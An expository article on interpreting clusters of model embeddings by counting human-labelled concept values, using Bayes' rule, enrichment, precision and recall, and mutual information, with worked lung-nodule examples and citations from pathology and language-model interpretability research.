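# Describing clusters of learned representations by the concepts found in them

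## Embeddings, clusters and concept values

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a trained machine-learning model uses to represent an input or part of one, such as a word in a sentence or a small square of an image. Inputs that the model processes in similar ways tend to have embeddings that lie close together, so a clustering algorithm can sort a large collection of embeddings into groups of near neighbours, or clusters. People can't interpret these numbers directly. A simple way to find out what the embeddings in a cluster have in common is to count the properties that people have already recorded for the corresponding inputs. If most of the words in a cluster are past-tense verbs, or most of the image squares come from pictures of malignant tumours, that shared property gives the cluster a readable description.

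This work has two main strands, one in pathology and one on language. In pathology, Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, clustered small squares of prostate tissue and compared how often each cluster occurred in patients whose cancer returned and in those whose cancer did not. *Information maximization-based clustering of histopathology images using deep learning* later grouped mouse pancreas tissue into 14 clusters, and Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko (2024), in *FI-CBL*, extended the counting from a single two-way split to several properties at once. The language strand began when Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered word embeddings from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and compared the clusters with grammatical and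 semantic categories. Later papers applied much the same procedure to models of program code.

### From an input to its embeddings

In the procedure of Utkin and colleagues, a program cuts an image, such as one of a lung nodule (a small growth that may or may not be cancer), into patches of equal size and feeds each patch to an autoencoder. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) describes an autoencoder as an encoder, a latent representation and a decoder. The encoder turns the input x into a vector h, the latent representation, and the decoder turns h back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the reconstruction error, for instance the average squared difference between x and its approximation, is small. When h is much shorter than x, the encoder cannot copy all of x and has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding it. After training, h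 serves as the embedding of the patch. In one experiment by Utkin and colleagues, each patch shows a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, and the embedding represents its 784 pixel values with 16 numbers.

This training needs no labels. Two patches end up close together because the model can reconstruct them from similar numbers, and that similarity may reflect brightness or texture as easily as a feature a doctor would name.

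A language model produces embeddings as it processes text through a series of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per word and uses it and the vectors of the surrounding words to compute a new vector, which is the word's embedding at that layer. The word "bank" therefore has a different embedding at the last layer in "She paid money into the bank" than in "They walked along the bank". (BERT splits some words into pieces, in which case Dalvi and colleagues average the vectors of the pieces.) The version of BERT they studied has 12 layers, so the six-word sentence about money yields 72 embeddings, not counting the six vectors that enter the first layer. An analyst normally picks one layer and clusters its embeddings.

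### Three ways to form clusters

Yamamoto and colleagues used k-means to form their clusters, Dalvi and colleagues used hierarchical merging, and Utkin and colleagues used a mixture model. Dividing four points into two clusters is enough to illustrate all three algorithms. The points are the corners of a rectangle, at (0, 0), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but the arithmetic is the same.

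K-means begins with a chosen number of centres, often placed at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres. Suppose the points are the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). If the centres start at (0, 0) and (3, 0), the algorithm separates the left side from the right, and the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1. If they start at (1.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), it separates the bottom from the top and stops with a sum of 4 × 1.5² = 9, because every point already belongs to its nearest centre. Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) note in *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* that k-means is very sensitive to its starting centres for this reason, and that researchers usually run it several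 times and keep the best result.

Hierarchical merging starts with every point as its own cluster and joins two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion (1963), each step joins the pair whose merger adds least to the total sum of squares. Merging clusters of a and b members whose centres are a distance d apart adds ab/(a + b) × d². Joining two corners on the same short side of the rectangle adds 0.5, and joining two on the same long side adds 4.5, so the method forms the left and right pairs. Joining those two pairs would add 9. The merging can continue until one cluster remains, which gives a tree of nested clusters, or stop at a preset number of clusters, as in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022). The method needs no random starting centres, but it never undoes a merger.

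Because of the factor ab/(a + b), merging larger clusters adds more to the total at the same distance. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) illustrates this with three groups of points on a line: A has 4n points, and B and C have n each. Merging A with B adds 20n to the total and merging B with C adds 18n, so Ward's criterion joins B to C. These figures imply that B lies 5 units from A and 6 from C, so B joins the farther group. The result also depends on how the criterion is stated, and Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, warned that the literature and common software state it in different ways. Bertrand and colleagues, for example, write it as the smallest *mean* squared distance within the merged cluster. That mean is 4 for A with B and 9 for B with C, so their version would join B to A.

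Ward's method is also hard to scale because it compares all pairs of points, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that it used 229 gigabytes for 200,000 word embeddings and failed on larger sets. K-means handled 500,000 with under 18 gigabytes, though they say its clusters may be less coherent in meaning.

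A mixture model treats the embeddings as draws from several overlapping distributions, usually Gaussian, each with its own centre, shape and share of the data. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits these distributions by alternating between two steps, which *Classic machine learning methods* (2023) presents alongside those of k-means. The expectation step computes the probability that each distribution produced each point. The maximisation step re-estimates the distributions, and each new centre is an average of all the points weighted by these probabilities. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes EM as k-means with memberships anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if two equally common distributions of unit spread have centres at (0, 0.5) and (3, 0.5), a point at (1, 0.5) belongs to the left one with probability 0.82 and to the right one with probability 0.18, whereas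 k-means would assign it wholly to the left. An analyst who needs to count whole members can place each embedding in its most probable cluster.

### Concepts, and who assigns them

A concept is a property that people can recognise and name, and a concept value is one of the forms it can take. In the lung example of Utkin and colleagues, the concept Contour has the values smooth, grainy and spicules (thin spikes at the edge of the nodule). Inclusion has the values homogeneous and necrosis (dead tissue). Diagnosis, with the values benign and malignant, is what the doctor ultimately wants to know, but it is counted like any other concept. For words, part of speech is a concept and "noun" is one of its values.

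*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept more strictly, as a symbol tied to a set of examples. The concept "red" is the word together with all the red objects in the collection. An object's membership in the set is 1 or 0, or a probability such as 0.9 if there is doubt. Someone must decide which objects are red before anyone can count the red objects in a cluster.

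In medicine, an expert who has examined the image usually supplies the concept values. For text the sources are more varied, and Dalvi and colleagues used several. They took some values from existing word lists: WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and LIWC, which sorts words into psychological categories. They derived others from simple rules, such as whether a word has a capital letter or opens its sentence. For parts of speech and similar categories, they trained automatic taggers on annotated text and ran them over their own corpus. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) uses the same approach. A tagger's mistakes enter the counts, and since these taggers were versions of BERT, their mistakes may well correlate with the clusters that BERT's embeddings form.

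Language models have begun to supply labels too. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) combines predefined syntactic labels for pieces of code with labels from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses more than 33,000 concepts that a language model named and a second, specially trained model assigned to passages of text. The paper also warns that a language model can give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise as a concept.

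Some studies name a cluster by examining its most central members instead of counting concepts across the cluster. Yamamoto and colleagues showed an expert pathologist the patches nearest to a cluster's centre and asked what they meant. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does the same for a robot-control model, using a vision-language model instead of a pathologist. This approach can reveal properties that a predefined list of concepts would miss. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, consider the fixed list the main limitation of methods that rely on predefined concepts. However, the name is based on only a few central members, and whoever chooses it has already seen them. A count covers every member, and anyone with the same labels can repeat it.

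### Concept directions and concept bottlenecks

Two other methods also connect embeddings with human concepts and are easy to confuse with describing clusters. *SEMASIA* (2026) mentions them together as formal versions of the idea that concepts lie along a small number of directions in embedding space.

One method looks for a direction that represents a concept. The analyst collects embeddings of inputs that have a certain concept value and of inputs that lack it, then trains a simple classifier to separate them with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents the concept. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, uses this method, and the probing classifiers of language research are similar. These methods use concept labels to find the direction, whereas a clustering algorithm forms its clusters without them. The two approaches can disagree completely.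 Suppose four embeddings lie at the corners of a rectangle, with the left pair in one cluster and the right pair in another. If the upper two are malignant and the lower two benign, a horizontal line separates them without error, but each cluster contains one of each kind, so counting concept values shows no difference between the clusters. An even mixture in a cluster is therefore not evidence that the model fails to represent a concept. Dalvi and colleagues give one reason to prefer clusters to probing, which is that a powerful classifier's success may come more from its own training than from the embeddings.

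A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction for an input x as f(g(x)), where g maps the input to concept values and f maps those values to the answer. A bottleneck model for lung nodules would first have to estimate Contour and Inclusion, and could use only those estimates to reach a diagnosis. Training such a model requires concept labels. Describing clusters uses labels only after training, so it works on models without a bottleneck, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the concepts at all. The two methods can be combined. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) clusters embeddings inside a concept-based model to find finer sub-concepts, and names each one after its best match in a bank of known concepts that were not used in the initial training.

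### The table of counts

Once every embedding has a cluster and a set of concept values, everything needed for the description fits in one table, with clusters as rows and concept values as columns. In a small lung example, Utkin and colleagues suppose ten images, each cut into four patches. Two images are benign, smooth and homogeneous, and two are benign, grainy and homogeneous. Four are malignant and homogeneous with spicules, and two are malignant and grainy with necrosis. The 40 embeddings fall into three clusters. K1 holds patches of background, K2 holds nodules that have spicules or are grainy with necrosis, and K3 is meant for homogeneous nodules with a smooth or grainy contour.

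The paper reports fractions, which can be converted to counts. For example, 5/16 of the patches from images with spicules are in K2. Four such images make 16 patches, so 5 of those patches are in K2.

| Cluster | Diagnosis: malignant | Diagnosis: benign | Contour: smooth | Contour: grainy | Contour: spicules | Inclusion: homogeneous | Inclusion: necrosis | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
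| K1 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| K2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| K3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| All clusters | 24 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 40 |

A patch counts under "spicules" if the image it came from has that label, whatever the patch itself shows. Every patch has exactly one value for each concept, so it is counted in its cluster's row once under Diagnosis, once under Contour and once under Inclusion. The counts for each concept therefore add up to the size of the cluster. In the row for K2, which has 7 patches, the sums are 7 + 0, 0 + 2 + 5 and 5 + 2.

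Each description of a cluster divides one number in the table by another, and its meaning depends on the divisor. For example, 5 patches in K2 come from images with spicules. Dividing 5 by the row total of 7 gives the share of K2's patches that come from such images. Dividing 5 by the column total of 16 gives the share of all patches from such images that fall in K2.

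## Counting concept values in a cluster and relating the counts by Bayes' rule

Utkin and colleagues call their method FI-CBL, short for Frequentist Inference Concept-Based Learning. "Frequentist" here means that every probability is a share of the patches in the data, so four counts are enough to compute all of them. Let n be the number of embeddings, n(v) the number that have concept value v, n(K) the number in cluster K, and n(v, K) the number that are in K and have v. The method uses four ratios of these counts:

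- p(v) = n(v) / n is the base rate, the share of all embeddings that have v.
- p(K) = n(K) / n is the cluster's share of all embeddings.
- p(K | v) = n(v, K) / n(v) is the cluster likelihood, the share of the embeddings with v that fall in K.
- p(v | K) = n(v, K) / n(K) is the concept frequency, the share of K's embeddings that have v.

The vertical bar means "given". For spicules and cluster K2 in the lung example, the base rate is 16/40 = 0.4, the cluster's share is 7/40 = 0.175, the cluster likelihood is 5/16 = 0.31 and the concept frequency is 5/7 = 0.71. A description such as "71% of these patches come from images with spicules" gives the concept frequency.

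### Why the totals cancel

Bayes' rule gives the concept frequency in terms of the other three ratios:

p(v | K) = p(K | v) × p(v) / p(K)

In this formula the base rate p(v) is the prior, the probability that an embedding has v before anyone knows its cluster. The concept frequency p(v | K) is the posterior, the probability once the cluster is known. Putting in the counts gives

p(v | K) = [n(v, K) / n(v)] × [n(v) / n] ÷ [n(K) / n] = n(v, K) / n(K)

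Both n(v) and n cancel, leaving the count in one cell of the table divided by the size of the cluster. For spicules in K2, 5/16 × 16/40 is 5/40, and dividing that by 7/40 gives 5/7. Utkin and colleagues reach the same reduced formula.

The same shortcut works outside clustering. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) imagine a physician who cannot read and has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a disease, and 8 of those 10 showed a symptom. Of the 990 others, 95 showed it too. To find the probability that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, she computes 8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078. A medical student who knows the same facts as percentages (1% have the disease, 80% of those show the symptom, and so do 9.6% of the rest) has to compute 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) to get the same answer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that the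 version with counts is older and corresponds to a proposition in Thomas Bayes' 1763 essay. In their experiments, people without statistical training used Bayesian reasoning for up to half of their answers when given counts.

Counts also show how many patches a percentage is based on. If one patch in K2 changed from spicules to another contour, the frequency of spicules there would fall by 14 percentage points. In K1, which has 28 patches, the same change would lower the frequency by less than 4 points.

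### The lung-nodule data, cell by cell

The ten images are of only four types, so the counts by concept value show how the patches of each type divide among the clusters. The "smooth", "spicules" and "necrosis" columns in the table each count the patches of one type, and subtracting the necrosis counts from the grainy counts gives the benign grainy type. In K1, for example, this gives 12 − 6 = 6 patches.

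| Image type | Images | Patches | In K1 | In K2 | In K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, smooth, homogeneous | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Benign, grainy, homogeneous | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Malignant, spicules, homogeneous | 4 | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Malignant, grainy, necrosis | 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |

For malignant patches, the cluster likelihoods are 16/24, 7/24 and 1/24, and the concept frequencies are 16/28, 7/7 and 1/5. The next table has the figures for every concept value to two decimal places.

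| Concept value | Base rate | Likelihood of K1 | Likelihood of K2 | Likelihood of K3 | Frequency in K1 | Frequency in K2 | Frequency in K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Benign | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Smooth | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Grainy | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
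| Spicules | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Homogeneous | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Necrosis | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The three likelihoods for malignant add to 1 because every malignant patch is in some cluster. The frequencies of malignant and benign in K1 also add to 1, because every patch in K1 is one or the other. But the likelihoods of K1 for malignant and benign need not add to 1. Here they are 0.67 and 0.75, which add to 1.42. Checking these sums is a quick way to tell which quantity a paper reports when its wording is unclear.

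The frequencies of individual concept values do not determine how often those values occur together. In K2, spicules and homogeneous both have a frequency of 0.71, and they describe the same five patches. In K1, grainy and benign both have a frequency of 0.43, or 12 patches each, but only 6 patches are both grainy and benign. The other 6 grainy patches come from malignant images with necrosis. Only the table by image type shows this. From the frequencies alone, a reader might well assume that the same 12 patches are both grainy and benign.

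Each patch in K2 has a definite contour label, and the frequency of 0.71 means that five of the seven labels are "spicules", not that anyone is 71% sure about a particular patch. By contrast, the probability of 0.9 that an object is red, in Barbiero and colleagues' definition of concepts, expresses uncertainty about a single object. If a doctor supplied probabilities of that kind, an analyst could add them up instead of counting labels. Seven patches with a probability of 5/7 each would give the same total as five patches that certainly have spicules and two that certainly don't, so it would be worth reporting which of the two produced the frequency.

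Utkin and colleagues describe the prior as a share of images but compute it from patches. This makes no difference in their example because every image has four patches, so 6 of the 10 images and 24 of the 40 patches are malignant. Suppose each malignant image had eight patches, distributed among the clusters in the same proportions as before. The share of malignant images would still be 0.6, but the share of malignant patches would be 48/64 = 0.75. Using 0.6 as the prior with likelihoods and cluster sizes computed from patches would then give frequencies in K1 of 0.58 for malignant and 0.44 for benign, which add to more than 1. The correct frequency of malignant patches in K1 is 32/44, or 0.73. The number of patches per image does vary in real data. In the prostate study by Yamamoto and colleagues, it averaged 8,770, with a standard deviation of 2,430.

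### Checking the frequencies against the base rate

By the law of total probability, the concept frequencies must average to the base rate if each cluster counts in proportion to its size:

p(v) = p(v | K1) × p(K1) + p(v | K2) × p(K2) + p(v | K3) × p(K3)

For malignant patches, K1 contributes 16/28 × 0.7 = 0.4, K2 contributes 1 × 0.175 = 0.175, and K3 contributes 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025. These sum to the base rate of 0.6 because each product is a cluster's count of malignant patches divided by the total number of patches (16/40, 7/40 and 1/40), and the three counts cover all 24 malignant patches. An unweighted average of the three frequencies would be wrong. It happens to be close for malignant, at 0.59, but for necrosis it is 0.17 when the base rate is 0.20.

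The check fails if an analyst leaves out a cluster and keeps the old base rate. Analysts often leave some out; Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, automatically removed clusters that included white background without tissue. Without the background cluster K1, the lung data would have 12 patches, of which 8 are malignant. The base rate to use with K2 and K3 would then be 0.67 instead of 0.60.

The same equation limits how far a large cluster can depart from the base rate. K1 has 28 patches, but only 24 patches in total are malignant, so its frequency of malignant patches could not exceed 24/28, or 0.86. It also could not be lower than 12/28, or 0.43, since only 16 patches are benign. K2 and K3 are small enough to have any frequency from 0 to 1. So it's not surprising when the smallest clusters have the most striking descriptions.

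### A pure cluster can miss most of a concept value

All seven patches in K2 come from malignant images, so the concept frequency p(malignant | K2) is 1. It is used to infer the diagnosis when the cluster is known, and within this data set any patch in K2 comes from a malignant image. The cluster likelihood p(K2 | malignant) is used to infer the cluster when the diagnosis is known. It is only 0.29, because K2 contains seven of the 24 malignant patches. Someone who guessed that a malignant patch was in K2 would be wrong 17 times out of 24, and K1 would be a much better guess. It is fair to call K2 a malignant cluster, but calling it "the malignant cluster" could wrongly suggest that it contains most of the malignant patches.

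Dividing one definition by the other shows when the two quantities differ:

p(v | K) / p(K | v) = n(v) / n(K)

They are equal only if both are zero or the cluster has as many members as there are embeddings with the value. For malignant patches and K2 the ratio is 24/7, or about 3.4. It is usually much larger when there are many clusters. Yamamoto and colleagues formed 100 clusters, and the likelihoods for any one value add to 1, so they average 0.01. The concept frequencies for a value don't have to add to 1, so every member of dozens of clusters could have the same value.

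Confusing the two probabilities is a well-known mistake in medicine. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recount David Eddy's 1982 report on a breast cancer problem with the same figures as the physician's disease. In it, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who do. The probability of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%, close to the probability of a positive test given cancer. In the lung data, the same mistake would make K2 seem 29% malignant when it is entirely malignant.

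In *V-Measure*, Rosenberg and Hirschberg use precision for the share of a cluster that belongs to a class, and recall for the share of the class that falls in the cluster. A class is a set of items with the same label, so precision is the concept frequency and recall is the cluster likelihood. They also explain why improving one usually makes the other worse. If all 40 patches were in one cluster, recall for malignant would be 1, but precision would be only the base rate of 0.6. If every patch had its own cluster, each cluster would be pure, but recall for malignant would be at most 1/24. Purity therefore tends to improve as the number of clusters grows, even if the extra clusters reveal nothing new.

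A common compromise is the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which in terms of counts is 2 × n(v, K) / [n(v) + n(K)]. For malignant patches it is 32/52 = 0.62 in K1, 14/31 = 0.45 in K2 and 2/29 = 0.07 in K3. K1 scores highest because it is big enough to include most of the malignant patches, but it is the cluster of background patches, so "malignant" describes it poorly. A combined score does not show how much precision and recall each contributed, so it seems better to report both.

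*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) measures both quantities for five language models' embeddings of mentions of people, places and organisations. The concept value is the entity that a mention refers to. Unlike the methods described so far, this one uses the labels to form the clusters. The centre of the Joe Biden cluster, for example, is the average embedding of the mentions of Biden. Purity is the share of a cluster's mentions that refer to its entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's mentions that the cluster contains. Purity falls if a model gives similar embeddings to mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state. Inverse purity falls if the embeddings for "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names for the same basketball team, are far apart.

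In Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, embeddings of the two Georgias were mixed before the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8. Mentions with very different names remained difficult, and the F-measure for the basketball team was only 0.5. Sakata and colleagues also found that random vectors with enough coordinates score almost perfectly on these measures, so they reduced all embeddings to 20 coordinates before comparing them. High purity and high inverse purity together therefore do not prove that a model has learned anything about the entities.

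In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a similar gap using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal vectors in terms of many features, only a few of which are active for any piece of text. Researchers normally interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, much as one might describe a cluster from its members. If all those texts are about watermelons, the feature looks like a watermelon feature, but researchers still don't know how many texts about watermelons leave it inactive.

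Tian and colleagues collected 15 activating texts for each feature, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts that activated it. They examined 1,347 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Bad imitations probably don't explain most of the cases where a new text failed to activate the feature. Human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of those failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

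Most of the interpretable features responded to most of the new texts, but average sensitivity declined as the number of features grew. One known cause is that a general feature such as "math" can stay inactive when a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Splitting a cluster has a similar effect on cluster likelihoods, since members that move to a new cluster no longer count towards the old one. The comparison is not exact, because each embedding counts in only one cluster, whereas a text can activate several features at once, so the sensitivities of different features to the same concept don't have to add to 1.

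### What Bayes' rule adds to counting

When the prior is the base rate in the same data, Bayes' rule gives n(v, K) / n(K), which can be computed directly from the counts in the table. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that their physician can therefore rationally ignore the base rate of the disease, because her count of 8 against 95 already reflects how rare it is.

Their argument depends on what they call natural sampling, in which cases are counted as they occur and nobody fixes the size of the groups in advance. Suppose a researcher instead recruits 100 people with the physician's disease and 100 without it. About 80 of the first group and 10 of the second will show the symptom, so the share of people with the symptom who have the disease is 80/90, or 0.89. That is correct for the sample but far too high for the population, where the answer is still 0.078. The rates of the symptom within each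 group, 80% and about 10%, are still usable as likelihoods, and Bayes' rule makes it possible to combine them with a prior from another source.

Yamamoto and colleagues did this in effect, although they did not present it as Bayes' rule. Of the 842 patients in their main analysis, 79, or 9%, had a recurrence of cancer within a year. They formed their clusters from images of 100 patients, and chose the patients without recurrence to match the years of surgery of those with it. The numbers of patients left for the later tests imply that 39 of the 100 had a recurrence within a year. A plain count of a cluster's patches would have reflected this selection. Instead they gave each cluster an impact score,

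p(K | recurrence) / [p(K | recurrence) + p(K | no recurrence)]

which is what Bayes' rule gives if both outcomes have a prior of 0.5. A score above 0.5 means that the cluster takes up a larger share of the patches from patients with recurrence than of the patches from other patients. It is not the probability that a patient's cancer will return.

For the lung data, with malignant in place of recurrence, K1 has a score of 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.75) = 0.47 and a concept frequency of 0.57. Yamamoto and colleagues shaded regions with scores above 0.5 red and those below it blue, so they would have shaded K1 blue even though most of its patches come from malignant images. K1 contains more malignant patches than benign ones because the data has more of them, but it contains a larger share of the benign patches. K3 has a score of 0.14 and a frequency of 0.20. For K2 both numbers are 1, and any other prior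 that left some chance of malignancy would also give 1, because no benign patch fell in that cluster. K2 has only seven patches, though, and a single benign one would bring both numbers below 1.

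## Comparing a concept's frequency with its base rate

In the lung data, K1 contains patches of background. Of these patches, 57% come from malignant images and 79% come from images with homogeneous nodules. These figures are high because the whole data set is 60% malignant and 80% homogeneous, so a random sample of patches would give similar percentages. Someone who didn't know these base rates might mistake K1 for a cluster of malignant, homogeneous tissue.

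### Enrichment

Enrichment corrects for this by dividing the concept frequency by the base rate:

enrichment = p(v | K) / p(v)

A result of 1 means that the value is as common in the cluster as in the whole data set. A result above 1 means it is more common in the cluster, and a result below 1 means it is less common.

| Concept value | Base rate | Enrichment in K1 | Enrichment in K2 | Enrichment in K3 |
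|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Benign | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Smooth | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Grainy | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Spicules | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
| Homogeneous | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Necrosis | 0.20 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 0.00 |

Every enrichment in K1 is close to 1, as expected for a cluster of background. In K2, frequency and enrichment lead to different descriptions of Inclusion. "Homogeneous" is more frequent (71%) than "necrosis" (29%), but necrosis has the higher enrichment (1.43), and homogeneous patches are slightly less common in K2 than elsewhere.

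Bayes' rule implies that enrichment also equals p(K | v) / p(K), so an analyst can start from either the rows or the columns of the table. Dividing the observed count by the expected count also gives the same number. K2 has 7 of the 40 patches, so its expected count is 1.4 of the 8 necrosis patches. It has 2, so its enrichment is 2/1.4, or 1.43. Claudio Quiros, Coudray and colleagues (2024) use this calculation in *Mapping the landscape of histomorphological cancer phenotypes using self-supervised learning* and call the result "fold". They sorted image tiles from lung tumours into 46 clusters and looked for clusters enriched in any of five growth patterns that pathologists had marked on slides.

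Ranking descriptions by enrichment instead of frequency replaces a bias towards common values with a bias towards rare ones. A frequency cannot exceed 1, so the maximum enrichment is 1 divided by the base rate, or 1.25 for homogeneous and 5 for necrosis. K3 is entirely homogeneous, yet its enrichment for that value is only 1.25.

An example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both problems. A unit in a neural network is given six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and responds only to the dogs and the cat. If those three pictures are treated as a cluster, "animal" and "pet" both have a frequency of 1, although "animal" is true of all six pictures. Their enrichment differs, at 1 for "animal" and 2 for "pet". But "dog" and "cat" also have an enrichment of 2, so enrichment doesn't distinguish the right description from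 one that is too narrow. Intersection over union does. It is the number of pictures that are in the cluster and fit the description, divided by the number that do either, and it gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on units from vision and language models. For each unit, they took the correct concept and either randomly added labels until about twice as many inputs had it, or randomly removed half of its labels. A good measure should fall after either change. The share of a unit's active inputs that have the concept, which corresponds to concept frequency, never fell when they added labels. They call this share recall because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, whereas Rosenberg and Hirschberg would call it precision. The counterpart of the cluster likelihood fell for only 46% of units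 when they removed labels. Within one cluster, enrichment is the cluster likelihood divided by a constant, so it should have the same weakness.

Five measures passed both tests, including intersection over union, the F-measure and ordinary correlation. Correlation also did best at picking out the correct concept for units whose function was already known. For a cluster and a concept value it is

[n × n(v, K) − n(v) × n(K)] / √{n(v) × [n − n(v)] × n(K) × [n − n(K)]}

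In the lung data, malignant in K2 has the highest correlation, at 0.38. Benign in K3 has a higher enrichment but a correlation of 0.31, and necrosis in K2 has a correlation of only 0.10. Enrichment is still easier to explain to a doctor, so it seems reasonable to choose descriptions by correlation and report their enrichment and frequency.

### A summary over all clusters

An analyst may also want to know how much the clusters as a whole have to do with a concept. Mutual information answers this by averaging the logarithm of enrichment over all the cells of the table, with each cell weighted by its share of the patches:

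I = Σ p(v, K) × log₂ [p(v | K) / p(v)]

Here p(v, K) is the share of all patches that are in K and have v, and empty cells count as zero. The logarithm for a single cell is called pointwise mutual information. It is +1 when v is twice as common in K as it is overall, and −1 when v is half as common. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) uses it to find pairs of features that tend to be active together in models of gene activity in single biological cells.

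For Diagnosis, the sum is 0.19 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Since 60% of the patches are malignant, the diagnosis of a random patch carries slightly less, 0.97 bits, and knowing the patch's cluster provides about a fifth of that. K2 contributes 0.129 bits, K3 0.060 and K1 only 0.002, even though K1 has 70% of the patches. The clusters carry less information about Contour (0.11 bits) and Inclusion (0.05 bits).

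Mutual information, like purity, tends to grow with the number of clusters. If each patch had its own cluster, mutual information for Diagnosis would reach its maximum of 0.97 bits, but this value would be meaningless. Even with three clusters, mutual information is rarely zero by chance. Randomly assigning the 40 patches to groups of 28, 7 and 5 would give about 0.04 bits for Diagnosis on average, close to the figure for Inclusion.

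### When the base rate changes

The lung data is 60% malignant because Utkin and colleagues set it up that way. Suppose a clinic applies the same clusters to a population in which only 5% of patches come from malignant images. The odds form of Bayes' rule separates what changes from what can stay the same:

odds(v | K) = odds(v) × p(K | v) / p(K | not v)

The odds of v are the probability that an embedding has v divided by the probability that it does not. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For malignant in K1, the prior odds are 24/16 = 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is 0.667/0.75 = 0.889. Their product is 1.33, which matches the odds in K1, where 16 patches are malignant and 12 are benign.

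To find the frequency under another base rate, written π, one keeps the likelihoods and replaces the prior:

p(v | K) = π × p(K | v) / [π × p(K | v) + (1 − π) × p(K | not v)]

At π = 0.05, the frequency of malignant patches in K1 falls from 57% to 0.033/(0.033 + 0.713), or 4.5%, although nothing about the cluster has changed. In K3 it falls from 20% to 0.9%.

K2 stays at 100% malignant, but if one benign patch had been assigned to K2 instead of K1, K2 would be 88% malignant in the original data and only 20% malignant at the new base rate. When most patches are benign, even a small share of them can make a cluster mostly benign. A frequency of 100% in a small cluster is therefore poor evidence of what the cluster would contain in data with a different base rate.

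Changing the share of malignant images also changes the frequencies of the other concepts. If the mix of image types within each diagnosis stays the same, the frequency of homogeneous patches in K1 rises from 79% to 98%. Their base rate also rises to 98%, so this concept value still barely distinguishes K1 from the dataset as a whole.

Enrichment also changes, but less than the frequency does. For malignant in K1, it goes from 0.95 to 0.89, which is close to the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so it is a better figure to use across populations.

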